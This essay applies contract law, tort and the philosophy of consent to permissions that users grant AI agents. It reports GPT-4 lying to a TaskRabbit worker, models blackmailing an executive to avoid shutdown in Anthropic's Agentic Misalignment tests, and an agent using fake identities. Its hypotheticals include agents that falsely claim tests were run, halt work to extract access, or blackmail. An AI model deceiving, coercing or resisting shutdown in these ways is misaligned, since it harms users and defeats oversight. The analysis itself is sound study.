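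Section 164 covers a person who knew what she was signing but signed because of a false statement. If she was justified in relying on the statement, the contract is voidable, as a minor's is, so she may cancel it. The usual explanation for the difference is that Gaston never decided to enter the contract he signed, so there is nothing for him to cancel. The person who signed away the house did decide, though on false information, and might want to keep the deal after learning the truth. Making such contracts void would take that choice away from the victim.

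Whether a permission is void or voidable can also affect outsiders. In *Shogun Finance v Hudson*, an English case of 2003, a swindler used another man's driving licence to get a car on credit and then sold it to Mr Hudson, who suspected nothing. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the finance company had never made a contract with the swindler, so the car still belonged to the company. If the contract had been only voidable, Hudson would have kept the car. Suppose the vendor's agent gets its role by deceiving Dana, and the vendor sells copies of the firm's files to a research company that knows nothing of the deception. By analogy, the research company would be in a weaker position if Dana's approval was void than if it was voidable. The analogy is loose, because the firm still has its files after they are copied and the law on confidential information has its own rules.

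Even when the lie is about what the role allows, Dana's permission would often be voidable rather than void. Suppose the vendor tells her that the role cannot delete files, but the cloud company's control panel lists the role's powers two clicks away. She had a reasonable opportunity to learn the truth, so section 163 probably does not apply. She could still cancel under section 164, because failing to check does not normally make reliance on a false statement unjustified, unless the failure was so bad that it fell short of good faith and fair dealing.

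Trans-Lex's *Right to avoid the contract for fraudulent misrepresentation*, a commentary on principles of international commercial law, requires a person who cancels to give the other side clear and unambiguous notice. Dana could remove the role in the control panel at once, but that would only stop the access, and the vendor might take it for routine maintenance. She would be wise to write to the vendor as well as to its agent, because a message to the agent may not count as notice to the vendor. Delay is risky because a person who learns of the fraud and carries on as before may lose the right to cancel.

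### When nobody meant to deceive

A lie normally requires a speaker who knows that the statement is false, and it is hard to say whether an AI system ever meets that condition. OpenAI described the best-known example of an apparent lie by an AI system when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested the model before its release, had it seek help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that poor eyesight made the images hard for it to see. The worker then supplied the solution.

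The researchers had asked the model to write out its reasoning, and it had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. In a person, that would be good evidence of an intention to deceive. Sceptics reply that a language model produces plausible text, and that this was plausible text for a character in that situation. People still disagree about what GPT-4's successors intend.

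Contract law can often leave that disagreement aside, because section 164 lets the deceived party cancel if the misrepresentation was either fraudulent or material. Under section 162, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if its maker intends it to win agreement and either knows it is false or knows he lacks the confidence or evidence he claims to have, so fraud requires a finding about the maker's state of mind. A misrepresentation is material if it would be likely to lead a reasonable person to agree, or if its maker knows it would be likely to sway this particular person. Chest of Books' *Representations And Warranty*, which reproduces an older treatise, also lets the injured party cancel over a material false statement even if its maker was neither dishonest nor careless.

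Suppose the agent tells Dana that it has compressed a copy of her files and that every file opened correctly afterwards, but it never tested them. To undo her permission, she has to show that the statement was false, that it would probably sway a reasonable account manager, that it swayed her, and that she was justified in believing it. She does not have to prove what went on inside the model. The worker on TaskRabbit might have been able to make a similar case, since he asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot and it falsely said no. But his question was partly a joke, and nobody knows whether he would have refused a robot. He also had no authority to let a program past the puzzle, because it belonged to the website.

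The vendor might argue that the agent made the statement, not the company. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. Even if a court treated the agent as an outsider to the contract, section 164 would usually let Dana cancel unless the vendor had acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the false statement, and had already given something of value or relied on the deal.

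Some scholars think honest false statements do not need their own rule. Hoffer (2024), in *Misrepresentation*, points out that in both misrepresentation and mistake, a person agrees because of a false belief, and the remedy may be to cancel the contract and return what each side handed over. Hoffer argues that only deliberate fraud justifies separate treatment. If courts took that view, Dana would have to bring her complaint about the imaginary test under the rule on mistakes. She would have to prove more, because the mistake must usually concern a basic assumption of the deal and make a material difference to the exchange. She might still succeed, since the rule on one-sided mistakes helps a person whose error was the other party's fault.

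Intent still matters somewhat. According to the older treatise, a person who makes a false statement in good faith may lose the contract but is not liable for deceit, so Dana might be able to cancel the deal but not recover damages. If a false statement is not material, she can cancel only if it was fraudulent. Here the vendor's state of mind may matter more than the agent's. If its staff know that the agent regularly claims to have run tests it has not run, and still let it send those claims to customers, the vendor knows that it lacks the evidence it implies it has. That fits the wording of section 162, although applying the section to a company whose software writes the messages extends it.

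### The rule for trespass

The law of torts (civil wrongs such as trespass and battery) has its own rule for permission to enter a place or touch a body, since such permission is not always part of a contract. The main statement of the rule is section 892B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which appears in Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2023), a model jury instruction. Consent fails if the person giving it made a substantial mistake about the nature of the invasion of her interests or the extent of the harm to be expected, and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by a misrepresentation.

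Consent given by mistake is ineffective "for the unexpected invasion or harm", but the rest of it remains valid. If the vendor falsely tells Dana that the role cannot delete files, she has still given permission to move and compress them, but not to delete them. Cancelling a contract, by contrast, would normally undo the whole arrangement.

A mistake about reasons does not invalidate consent under section 892B. Fischer (1977), in *Fraudulently Induced Consent to Intentional Torts*, traced that limit to the first *Restatement of Torts*, whose drafters explained in a footnote that no court had imposed liability for fraud about a collateral matter when the fraud caused no substantial harm to the person. Fischer reviewed the cases and concluded that they did not support the limit, and that fraud always invalidates consent. Two exceptions to the limit support his conclusion. If a surgeon who wants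 a fee falsely tells a patient that amputation is needed to save his life, the patient knows what will happen to his leg, but nobody thinks his consent protects the surgeon. And if a man sells his watch for a counterfeit twenty-dollar bill, he knows that he is handing over a watch, yet the law treats the buyer as having taken it wrongfully.

The exception for property could produce odd results for grants to AI systems. Suppose the vendor lies about why it wants a budget and access to the payroll. If Dana transfers money to the vendor, the firm no longer has it, so her permission fails just as the watch seller's does. But the firm still has the payroll after the vendor reads it, so the exception does not obviously apply. The vendor could then be guilty of wrongfully taking fifty dollars while having permission to read everyone's salary.

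American judges have nevertheless used the distinction, and Kozinski (2004), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones*, applied it to electronic access. During a commercial lawsuit, a lawyer had subpoenaed the opposing company's internet provider for every email that anyone at the company had ever sent or received. The provider, which apparently had no lawyer, released a sample of 339 messages. Most had nothing to do with the case, and many were personal or legally privileged. A magistrate judge called the subpoena "patently unlawful". When the people whose emails had been read sued, Judge Chesney dismissed the claim because the provider had authorised the access.

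The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that permission to read stored messages is invalid if it would not be a defence to trespass. A busybody who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser, but a restaurant critic who poses as an ordinary diner is not, even if the owner would have turned away a known critic. The busybody's lie changes the nature of the visit, while the critic's concerns only a side issue. Kozinski admitted that these are "fine and sometimes incoherent distinctions", but thought the subpoena was like the busybody's lie, because its falsity turned an official inspection into private snooping. It made no difference that the provider could have objected. By the same reasoning, the vendor could not defend a false message by pointing out that Dana could have looked up the role.

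In *Theofel*, the court required more knowledge than section 892B does. The statute that protects stored messages also creates a crime, so carelessness about someone's mistake is not enough, and the defendant must have consciously used improper means to get permission. Intent therefore matters in a suit under that statute, although contract law could leave it aside. The court in *Theofel* looked at the bad faith of the people who sent the subpoena. If an AI agent invented a false authority without any employee's knowledge, a court would have to decide whether anyone had consciously used improper means.

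### Deal-breakers

Philosophers have debated the same distinction mainly in connection with sex. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that lying to get someone into bed is gravely wrong whenever the lie conceals a deal-breaker, a feature of the encounter that would make the other person unwilling, all things considered. On this view, such a lie invalidates consent, and sex without valid consent is a serious wrong. These lies can include ones about one's job or age, which many people think are shabby but not gravely wrong.

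Part of the argument concerns property. Aisha asks a friend to let her dog into his flat. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him the dog is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. When he finds a Chihuahua in his home, Aisha can hardly reply that he agreed to let in her dog, because he agreed to a Great Dane. Dougherty thinks Aisha has in effect trespassed, and that she would have done so even if she had only suspected that he might object to a Chihuahua and lied to be safe. A vendor that tests several false messages to see which one wins the most approvals is in much the same position. It may know nothing about Dana in particular, but it lies in case the truth would put her off.

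Dougherty argues that no feature of an act, including the breed of a dog, is important or trivial in itself. The person who holds the right decides which features matter, because people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and their intentions have unstated limits. A man who lets in a friend's dog does not mean to let in a rabid one. Suppose Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither woman knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney has not validly consented, but thinks Candace is blameless because she had good reason not to know.

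Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree that a lie about a deal-breaker invalidates consent but reject this explanation. They argue that if unknown deal-breakers invalidated consent, people who hardly know each other would have to question each other at length before doing anything that needs permission, because there is probably some fact that one of them would object to. Someone who later regretted an act because it turned out differently from what she expected would count as never having consented. And someone who found out about a lie and decided she did not mind would make her earlier consent valid after the fact.

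Their own explanation, which they also gave for the researcher who hid risk C, is that the requester takes control of the decision. Yadira knows that Dashawn worries about refugees. She tells him she is collecting for a charity that helps refugee children, and he gives her fifty dollars, which she keeps. His consent is invalid because she had reason to think the truth would change his mind and she hid it. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so she did not control Courtney's decision, and Courtney's consent is valid.

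According to Bromwich and Millum, Neil Manson thinks that deception undermines consent by degrees, as threats do. A deal-breaker is weak if the person would not have minded it had things been slightly different, and strong if she would have objected in almost any circumstances. On his view, only lies about strong deal-breakers invalidate consent. Bromwich and Millum reply that a victim would take no comfort from hearing that she might easily not have cared, since she did care and the liar exploited that. This is a good reply when the liar knew what she cared about. But Manson's view has some appeal when the person was wavering, because if many small things could have changed her decision, someone who supplied one of them may not have controlled what she decided.

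Tilton and Ichikawa think all these writers ask the wrong question. They argue that deal-breakers make a poor test, because a fact may put someone off only because she doesn't know another one. Dana might refuse an agent if she learned that it had failed a safety test last year, but accept it if she also learned that the vendor had since fixed the fault. The failed test is a deal-breaker by Dougherty's definition, but it would be strange if the vendor's silence about both facts made her permission invalid.

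On their view, someone who lies about what he will do may receive valid consent, but not to what he actually does. The friend with the flat validly consented to a Great Dane, but not to a Chihuahua. They support this with the case of a man who agrees to use a condom while secretly intending not to, then changes his mind and uses one. He has done only what his partner agreed to, so she must have consented to something. They also think a man who secretly removes a condom violates his partner's consent even if she later says she would not have minded. On Dougherty's account, her consent would stand, because the missing condom was not a deal-breaker for her.

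People rarely spell out everything they are agreeing to, so Tilton and Ichikawa rely on social conventions to fill the gaps. By convention, a "yes" to a kiss on the doorstep covers a kiss on the lips. The consent does not depend on whether the other person was honest about enjoying an art show, unless someone makes that a condition. This approach works less well for AI agents, because the conventions are only a few years old and nobody can yet say with confidence what a click on "Allow" includes by default. Tilton and Ichikawa accept that when conventions are unsettled, what a person has agreed to may be indeterminate. Until conventions form, people who grant access would do better to state their conditions in writing.

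### Four lies told to Dana

Suppose the vendor sends Dana one of four messages, each containing one false statement. The vendor's staff know the statement is false, and Dana would have refused if she had known the truth.

- What the role allows. The vendor tells her that the role cannot delete files, but it can.
- Why the role is needed. The vendor describes the role accurately, including deletion, but falsely claims that the cloud company will double its prices next month.
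- Who is asking. The role and the reasons are accurate, but the message carries the cloud company's name instead of the vendor's.
- A trivial matter. The vendor adds that it is based in Dana's town, which is untrue. Dana had told the agent that she likes to buy locally, and this tips a close decision.

None of the philosophers wrote about cloud accounts, so the verdicts in the table extend their tests.

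| | What the role allows | Why it is needed | Who is asking | A trivial matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract rules | Void if Dana had no reasonable chance to check, otherwise voidable | Voidable | Usually voidable in the United States | Voidable if she was justified in relying on it |
| Tort rule | No consent to deletion, but consent to the rest stands | Consent stands | Consent fails if the false name changes the nature of the access | Consent stands |
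| Dougherty | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Manson | Invalid | Depends on how firmly she would have refused | Probably invalid | Valid |
| Bromwich and Millum | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid, because the vendor knew that it mattered to her |
| Tilton and Ichikawa | Valid, but does not cover deletion | Valid and covers the access | Valid for the cloud company only | Valid and covers the access |

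In every row, the vendor has no secure permission to delete files after telling Dana that the role cannot do so. The rows differ on the agent's other work. Under the tort rule and Tilton and Ichikawa's view, an agent that only compressed files stayed within what Dana allowed. Under the views of Dougherty and of Bromwich and Millum, it had no valid permission even to compress files. A firm would need this broader conclusion if it wanted the vendor out of its account, but not if it wanted compensation for lost files.

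The lie about prices produces the sharpest disagreement, because Dana knew exactly what she was allowing. The restaurant critic's case supports the vendor, since the critic's hidden motives do not make him a trespasser. But the critic sees only what any diner sees in a room open to the public, while the vendor lied to get powers that the firm gives to almost nobody. Yadira's case is a closer comparison, since Dashawn also knew exactly what he was handing over. Tilton and Ichikawa allow that lies about reasons may invalidate consent in extreme cases, such as when a surgeon lies about the need for an invasive operation. The contract rule gives a sensible result without settling the philosophical question, because Dana can cancel when she learns the truth, or keep the agent if the savings turn out to be worth it.

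The lie about the vendor's town is a test of how much weight to give to unusual preferences. The vendor knew the statement was false and had no reason to include it except that Dana cared about the town. That counts against the vendor even though the lie seems minor and, under contract rules, a person may not be justified in relying on a statement about a matter of only peripheral importance.

Lies about who is asking are a practical problem with AI agents, because an agent can easily write under any name. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that an agent had used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes go into the software. The maintainer refused, so there was no permission whose validity could be disputed.

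If the maintainer had agreed, the fake identities might have been a large part of the reason, because people who look after shared software often have little to go on except a contributor's record and the opinions of others. On Tilton and Ichikawa's account, the agreement would have covered the person the maintainer believed was asking, who did not exist. Under section 892B, the agreement's validity would depend on whether the false identity changed the nature of the access or merely supplied a reason for granting it. The maintainer's position resembles the homeowner's more than the restaurant owner's, because a project may let everyone read its code without letting everyone change it.

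## When does pressure undo a permission?

Suppose the vendor tells Dana the whole truth about the wider role. She understands the message and would rather refuse, but she approves because of what will happen if she doesn't. The validity of her permission now depends on whether she gave it voluntarily. Nearly every agreement involves some pressure, since each side can usually withhold something the other wants, so Dana's feeling pushed is not enough to show that her permission is invalid.

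### Threats, offers and the baseline

The usual example of coercion is a robber who says "your money or your life". In the terms of Kiener's *Coercion*, the robber makes a threat because he proposes to make his victim worse off if she refuses. An employer who promises wages for work makes an offer because he proposes to make the worker better off if she accepts. Many philosophers think only threats coerce, because threats take options away and offers add them.

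Whether someone would be "worse off" depends on the point of comparison, which Robert Nozick called the baseline in an influential 1969 article. He distinguished what would normally happen from what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. Compared with a normal morning, this is an offer, but compared with how the owner ought to behave, it is a threat. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

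The choice of baseline matters for AI agents because a vendor largely decides what is normal. Suppose an agent freezes for an hour whenever a customer turns down a request. After a month of this, the agent's promise to keep working if the customer approves a request looks like an offer compared with what normally happens. But the promise is a threat by the moral baseline, because the customer paid for an agent that works.

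The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defined coercion in moral terms. On his theory, a proposal coerces only if it is wrongful and the victim is entitled to give in to it. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" is therefore coercing, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not. According to *Notes to Coercion*, which accompanies the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the subject, he accepted several baselines and chose between them depending on what was in dispute. Critics reply that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is plainly coercing someone, even if the threat is justified. But Kiener notes that these critics often admit they need some value judgement to explain when coercion invalidates consent.

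Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, imagines a club owner in financial trouble and a customer, Uncool, who wants to get into the VIP area. In one version, Uncool threatens to stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, Uncool threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner feels the same pressure and lets Uncool in both times, yet the consent seems valid only in the first version.

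Dougherty's explanation is that consent normally fails when someone attaches a penalty to refusing it and the person under pressure has a legitimate complaint about that penalty. The owner can legitimately complain about lies, but not about a customer who stays at home. Consent can fail in this way even when the requester isn't trying to manipulate anyone. In another of Dougherty's cases, Angry knows that he will lose control and smash Victim's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and he warns her out of concern. Her consent to the pinch is still invalid.

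This account is useful for AI systems because nobody has to decide whether a model intends to frighten people. If Dana approves only because the agent is known to damage the files of customers who refuse, her permission is invalid on this account, even if the agent never mentions the damage.

### What contract law counts as duress

American contract law divides duress into force and threats. Section 174 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* covers physical force. *Real Assent*, a textbook chapter, quotes the official comment that the victim is "a mere mechanical instrument", so no contract is formed. Someone who forces Dana's thumb onto a fingerprint reader therefore gets no permission, and the same should be true of an agent that takes control of her mouse and presses "Allow".

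Under section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a contract is voidable if an improper threat induced it and left the victim no reasonable alternative. Improper threats under section 176 include threats to commit a crime or tort, to have someone prosecuted, or to break a contract in bad faith. If the resulting terms are unfair, they also include threats to do something that would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person making the threat.

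Courts consider what else the victim could have done. For example, there is no duress if a supplier holds back goods to get a higher price but the buyer can get identical goods elsewhere. Courts do not ask whether a braver person would have held out, and according to *Duress by Threat* (2016), it does not matter if the victim is unusually timid.

Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, reject the requirement that the pressured party have no reasonable alternative. In their example, a manufacturer urgently needs a part to complete a government contract, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying and not paying would be about equally ruinous, so it would be reasonable to refuse, but Kiener and Patterson think the supplier is still coercing the manufacturer. They think duress depends on whether the person applying the pressure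 broke the rules for obtaining consent and so lost the standing to rely on it. This is a good argument against the requirement, but the example is less convincing because a supplier who has not promised a price is usually free to raise it.

Threats to do something otherwise lawful are harder to judge. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes asking whether the speaker would have done the act even if they could not have threatened it. If so, the speaker is giving a warning, and the listener is better off for hearing it. If not, the threat is contrived, and enforcing agreements it produces would encourage more such threats.

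Elhauge applies the test to a 1902 case. Fishermen had agreed to sail from San Francisco to Alaska for $50 each and 2 cents a salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the fixed payment to $100. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and could not find replacements in time for the short season, so it agreed. The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the increase. On the court's findings, the fishermen had no good reason to stop. They would have lost their wages and had to pay their own way home, so they would probably have kept fishing if they could not have made the threat. If another firm in Alaska had offered them $90, Elhauge would have treated their statement as a warning rather than a threat.

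### Can coerced consent be partly valid?

These rules treat consent as either valid or invalid. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting under Coercion*, argue that validity comes in degrees. They accept that a coercer gets no permission from the consent he extracts. Their argument concerns cases where one person makes the threat and a different person receives the consent.

In Bajaj and Tomlin's main example, a man threatens to kill a woman unless she has sex with a third person, who overhears the threat. Nobody can stop the killer, and she agrees. Bajaj and Tomlin, like several other philosophers, think the third person may have sex with her because it saves her life, but that he would have gravely wronged her by doing so if she had refused. They then change the example so that the killer demands only that she consent. Her agreement is now enough to save her, and anyone who went on to have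 sex with her would seriously wrong her.

It is hard to see how her consent could be valid in one case and invalid in the other, since she gives it under the same threat. Bajaj and Tomlin argue that it is partly valid in both. Fully valid consent removes a duty, but partly valid consent only weakens it, so the other person also needs a strong independent reason to act. He has one if acting will save her life, but not if her saying yes is enough to save her.

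Bajaj and Tomlin's best evidence is that it would be mistaken and insulting to call the sex fully consensual, even when it was permissible. The other person should also regret having wronged her, which would make little sense if he no longer owed her any duty. They compare him to a friend who promises not to worry your parents while you are travelling, and then tells them because you are in serious danger. The friend does the right thing but still breaks his promise.

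Dougherty explains such cases without degrees of validity. Suppose Bully will smash Victim's vase unless Bystander smashes her teapot, and Victim asks Bystander to smash the teapot. Dougherty thinks a sincere request like this is valid consent, because it makes Bystander Victim's representative. Bajaj and Tomlin object that consent does not usually require wanting the act. For example, someone who answers "May I come in?" with "If you must" has still consented.

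Their own view has a drawback too, because Victim cannot fully release the person who helps her. They reply that she can instead make the act permissible while it still counts as a wrong. That may not satisfy someone who wants to spare her rescuer any guilt.

The theories would differ if a criminal threatened to publish the firm's payroll unless the vendor's agent deleted a folder of evidence against him, and Dana asked the vendor to have it deleted. On Dougherty's view, the vendor would have valid consent. On Bajaj and Tomlin's view, the vendor could delete the folder to prevent the leak but would still owe the firm something, so it should at least keep a copy if it safely can.

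### Who is applying the pressure?

If the vendor's agent makes the threat, the vendor counts as the coercer, because it chose to let the agent write its requests. Even if a court treated the agent as an outsider, section 175 would usually let Dana cancel, with the same exception for an innocent vendor as in the rule on false statements.

An employer is entitled to put a good deal of pressure on an employee. If the owner tells Dana to approve the role or look for another job, the firm has still given its permission, because the account belongs to the firm and the owner can act on its behalf. But if the agent requests access to something of Dana's own, such as the messages on her private phone, the owner cannot grant that access by ordering her to approve it.

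For personal data, European and UK law requires consent to be "freely given", a much higher standard than the absence of duress. The ICO says people must be able to refuse without detriment and to withdraw consent easily. It also warns that freely given consent is difficult to obtain where there is an imbalance of power, particularly for employers and public authorities. So if Dana's manager politely asks for access to her private messages and she clicks to allow it, the manager may be unable to rely on her consent.

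Suppose instead that the manager threatens a bad review for anyone who has not switched the agent on, because head office counts activations. He does not care whether the agent ever reads a message. On Bajaj and Tomlin's account, a vendor that knows this is not permitted to use the access. Switching the agent on has already spared Dana the bad review, so the vendor has no strong reason to read her messages.

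Data protection law also restricts take-it-or-leave-it terms. Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a service was conditional on consent to processing it did not need, and a recital presumes that such consent is not free. The ICO gives the example of an online furniture store that will not complete a sale unless customers let it share their details with other shops. That consent is invalid, though the store may pass their details to the courier who delivers the sofa. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sorts a woman's mail has to read her letters, but it should not make the service conditional on her letting it train models on them.

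A company can overturn the presumption against such terms, but the ICO expects this to happen rarely. Companies may still offer incentives. A shop can give vouchers to members of its loyalty scheme, and the ICO does not consider non-members to suffer a detriment by missing out. A vendor might therefore offer a discount to customers who permit training. Whether the discount rewards agreement or penalises refusal depends on what the ordinary price would have been, which is the baseline problem again.

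A market can also leave people with little choice even when nobody has threatened them. If every bookkeeping service insists on access to its customers' bank accounts, a small trader may have to grant it. Contract law does not treat this as duress. Kiener and Patterson cite a 2018 American ruling about a painting that its owners had sold in order to reach safety. The court upheld the sale because the buyer had not caused their danger. Wertheimer defends such results because people in bad situations still need the power to consent. A cancer patient, for example, wishes he weren't ill, but he still wants to be able to authorise chemotherapy.

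In *Coercive wage offers* (1981), Zimmerman disagreed with Nozick about workers who must choose between a bad job and starvation. According to Kiener, Zimmerman thought an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the other from getting something better. A vendor comes close to this if it prevents customers from moving their files to a rival and then demands wider access.

Joel Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive even if the person making it did nothing to cause the other person's need. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child, on condition that she has sex with him. On Feinberg's view, a vendor that was the only source of something vital could coerce people just by naming its terms, but contract law does not go that far.

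### Repeated requests, deadlines and stopped work

An AI agent can keep asking long after a human salesman would have given up. Suppose a user refuses to share her contacts, and the agent asks again every ten minutes. This is ordinary negotiation if the agent offers a new reason or narrows its request each time. But if it only repeats itself, the interruptions become a small penalty for refusing, and she can fairly complain about them.

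The penalty for refusing an agent's repeated requests is usually too small to amount to duress. Kiener notes that even a threat to break someone's window may not invalidate consent, because the victim may have another way to escape the threat or may be able to claim compensation. Similarly, the user can probably mute or remove the agent. Dougherty argues that consent can make a wrongful act less grave without making it permissible, and this seems a reasonable way to think about a "yes" on the fifteenth request. The vendor's position is weaker when personal data is involved, because the ICO says that consent requests must not be unnecessarily disruptive or take advantage of inertia or inattention.

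A real deadline that the vendor didn't set doesn't undo a permission. When the agent tells a customer that the cloud company's discount ends on Friday, she may feel hurried, but she would be worse off not knowing. If the agent invents the deadline, it is lying about a reason to agree, and she can cancel if she was justified in believing it. The vendor may also set its own deadline, for example by offering to expand the service cheaply if she approves by five o'clock. Even if the vendor is bluffing and would accept at six, this is hard bargaining rather than duress, because losing a discount she was never owed leaves her no worse off than before.

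Agents that stop work until they get more access are the hardest to judge from the outside, since some of them really cannot continue. For example, an agent that says it cannot save files in a folder may be telling the truth because it lacks permission. Elhauge's test is easier to apply here than it was to the fishermen, whose salmon season nobody could repeat. An engineer could give a copy of the agent the same job with the same narrow role and no way to ask for a wider one. If the copy finishes the job, the original agent's claim that it had to stop was contrived.

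A vendor can be at fault even if its agent's warning is true. Suppose the agent correctly warns a customer that it will leave her files corrupted unless she gives it more access. The vendor had a duty not to corrupt her files, so the customer is in the same position as the person whom Angry warns about her glasses. Elhauge's test does not excuse the vendor, because it is meant only for threats of otherwise lawful acts.

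### Models that blackmailed an executive

Researchers have also observed AI models making threats. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers. In its best-known experiment, the model managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use the affair, but the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to prevent the shutdown.

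Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its rate fell to 37%. Opus 4 also made the threat more often in runs where it wrote that the scenario was real (about 55%) than in runs where it wrote that it was a test (6.5%).

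The experiment shows what these models could do under pressure, but it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary agent would threaten anyone. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. It has since reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and its later models do not blackmail anyone in this test. That is encouraging, but the test was well known by then, and newer models more often remark that they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of that awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

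If the executive had given in, his permission for the system to keep running with access to the company's mail would have been invalid under almost any of the theories. Revealing an affair may be lawful, so the wrong lies in using the secret to get something. Kiener and Patterson quote a 2018 English test of whether the demand had reasonable grounds and whether reasonable and honest people would think the threat a proper way to press it. An AI system that threatens a man's marriage to avoid being switched off fails the second part, and probably the first.

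Elhauge's test leads to the same conclusion, because the model would have had little reason to reveal the affair if it could not use it to bargain. Bajaj and Tomlin's theory does not make the grant valid either, because the system that made the threat also received the permission. In the story, no outside vendor had a contract to enforce, so the company could have switched the system off as soon as it learned of the threat.

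### Three ways of pressing Dana

Suppose Dana refuses the wider role, and the vendor tells her that the service will cost more when the contract ends in three months, because its staff will have to remove duplicates by hand if the role doesn't include the power to delete. Dana works out the cost and approves the role. Her permission is valid, because the vendor doesn't owe her firm any particular price after the contract ends, and she has three months to look for a competitor. Her position is the same as the club owner's when Uncool threatens a boycott.

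Now suppose the price stays the same, but on Thursday evening the agent stops halfway through moving the firm's invoices to cheaper storage. It can finish the job with its narrow role, and the contract requires it to. Instead it tells Dana it won't finish or put the invoices back until it has the wider role. The firm's tax return is due on Friday, so she approves. This is much like what the fishermen did. If the firm has no other way to get the invoices in time, the contract rule lets the firm cancel.

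If Dana could have restored last night's backup in an hour, a court might well find that she had a reasonable alternative. On Dougherty's view her consent would be invalid anyway, because she gave it to avoid a penalty that the vendor had no right to impose. Until the firm cancels, the agreement still stands under contract law, but on Dougherty's view the vendor already wrongs the firm if its agent uses the role on Thursday night.

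In the worst case, the agent has read in Dana's mail that she has applied for a job with a competitor, and it threatens to tell the owner unless she approves. This is blackmail for the same reasons as in Anthropic's experiment, even though the information is true and the owner might like to have it.

Dana would be risking the firm's files to protect her own secret, and she may not be entitled to do that. If she isn't, Wertheimer's theory implies that she was not coerced, and the owner could fairly blame her for giving in. But if the vendor knows why she approved, it cannot reasonably believe that she was deciding on the firm's behalf, so her permission still fails for lack of authority, even if it does not fail for duress.

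## Can persuasion without lies or threats undo a permission?

A persuasive enough requester may never need a lie or a threat. In a new version of the cloud case, Dana has already refused the wider role twice. The vendor's agent has worked in the firm's mailbox for months and has learned from her mail that the owner blamed her for the last storage bill, that she answers messages fastest just before she goes home, and that stories about other firms impress her more than statistics do. It opens a chat with her at 5.40 on the evening before the owner reviews the budget.

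The agent tells Dana plainly that the role would let it delete any file, and that it could save about half as much without that power. It answers all her questions correctly. It describes three small firms that cut their bills by a third, and mentions that the owner will see the figures in the morning. All of this is true, and the remark about the owner is not a threat, because the vendor has no say in the review. Dana approves after forty minutes. The next day she cannot quite explain why she changed her mind.

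She had capacity, authority and the facts, and nobody threatened her. If her permission is invalid, the persuasion itself must be to blame.

### Why her permission might stand

People usually recommend persuasion in place of force. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that we may reason with, persuade or entreat a person who is about to harm himself, but not compel him. Someone who offers a reason leaves the other person free to decide it is a bad one. The three firms are evidence of what the role might save, and the owner's review gives Dana a reason to care about the bill. If the vendor had to hold back its best arguments to get valid consent, she would have less information to decide with.

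According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that even manipulation rarely takes away a person's choice, because the manipulator relies on the victim to choose. She also doubts that a self-governing person would reject all such influence, since courtship is full of it. One reply in the entry is that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve the goals they have chosen. But Dana has no false beliefs and was under only slight pressure, so this reply does not obviously apply to her.

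### How true statements can control a choice

Patients are much less likely to agree to an operation when they hear it has a 10% chance of failure than when they hear it has a 90% chance of success. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (Kiener, 2021) uses this example to show how a doctor could get more patients to consent without saying anything false. This kind of influence, called a nudge, steers people through mental shortcuts while leaving their options open.

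Some defenders of nudges point out that the doctor has to use one wording or the other. The Encyclopedia answers with the example of a man on a packed underground train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a job rival out of the door just as it closes.

The vendor did something similar with emphasis, giving three stories to the savings and one sentence to the power to delete. It withheld nothing, so Bromwich and Millum's rule against withholding relevant facts does not cover this. But their reason for the rule is that a requester who withholds facts takes over part of the decision. That reason seems to extend to a requester who chooses which facts a person dwells on, though Bromwich and Millum do not say so. Kiener thinks a doctor can invalidate a patient's consent by making some of the evidence stand out and the rest fade.

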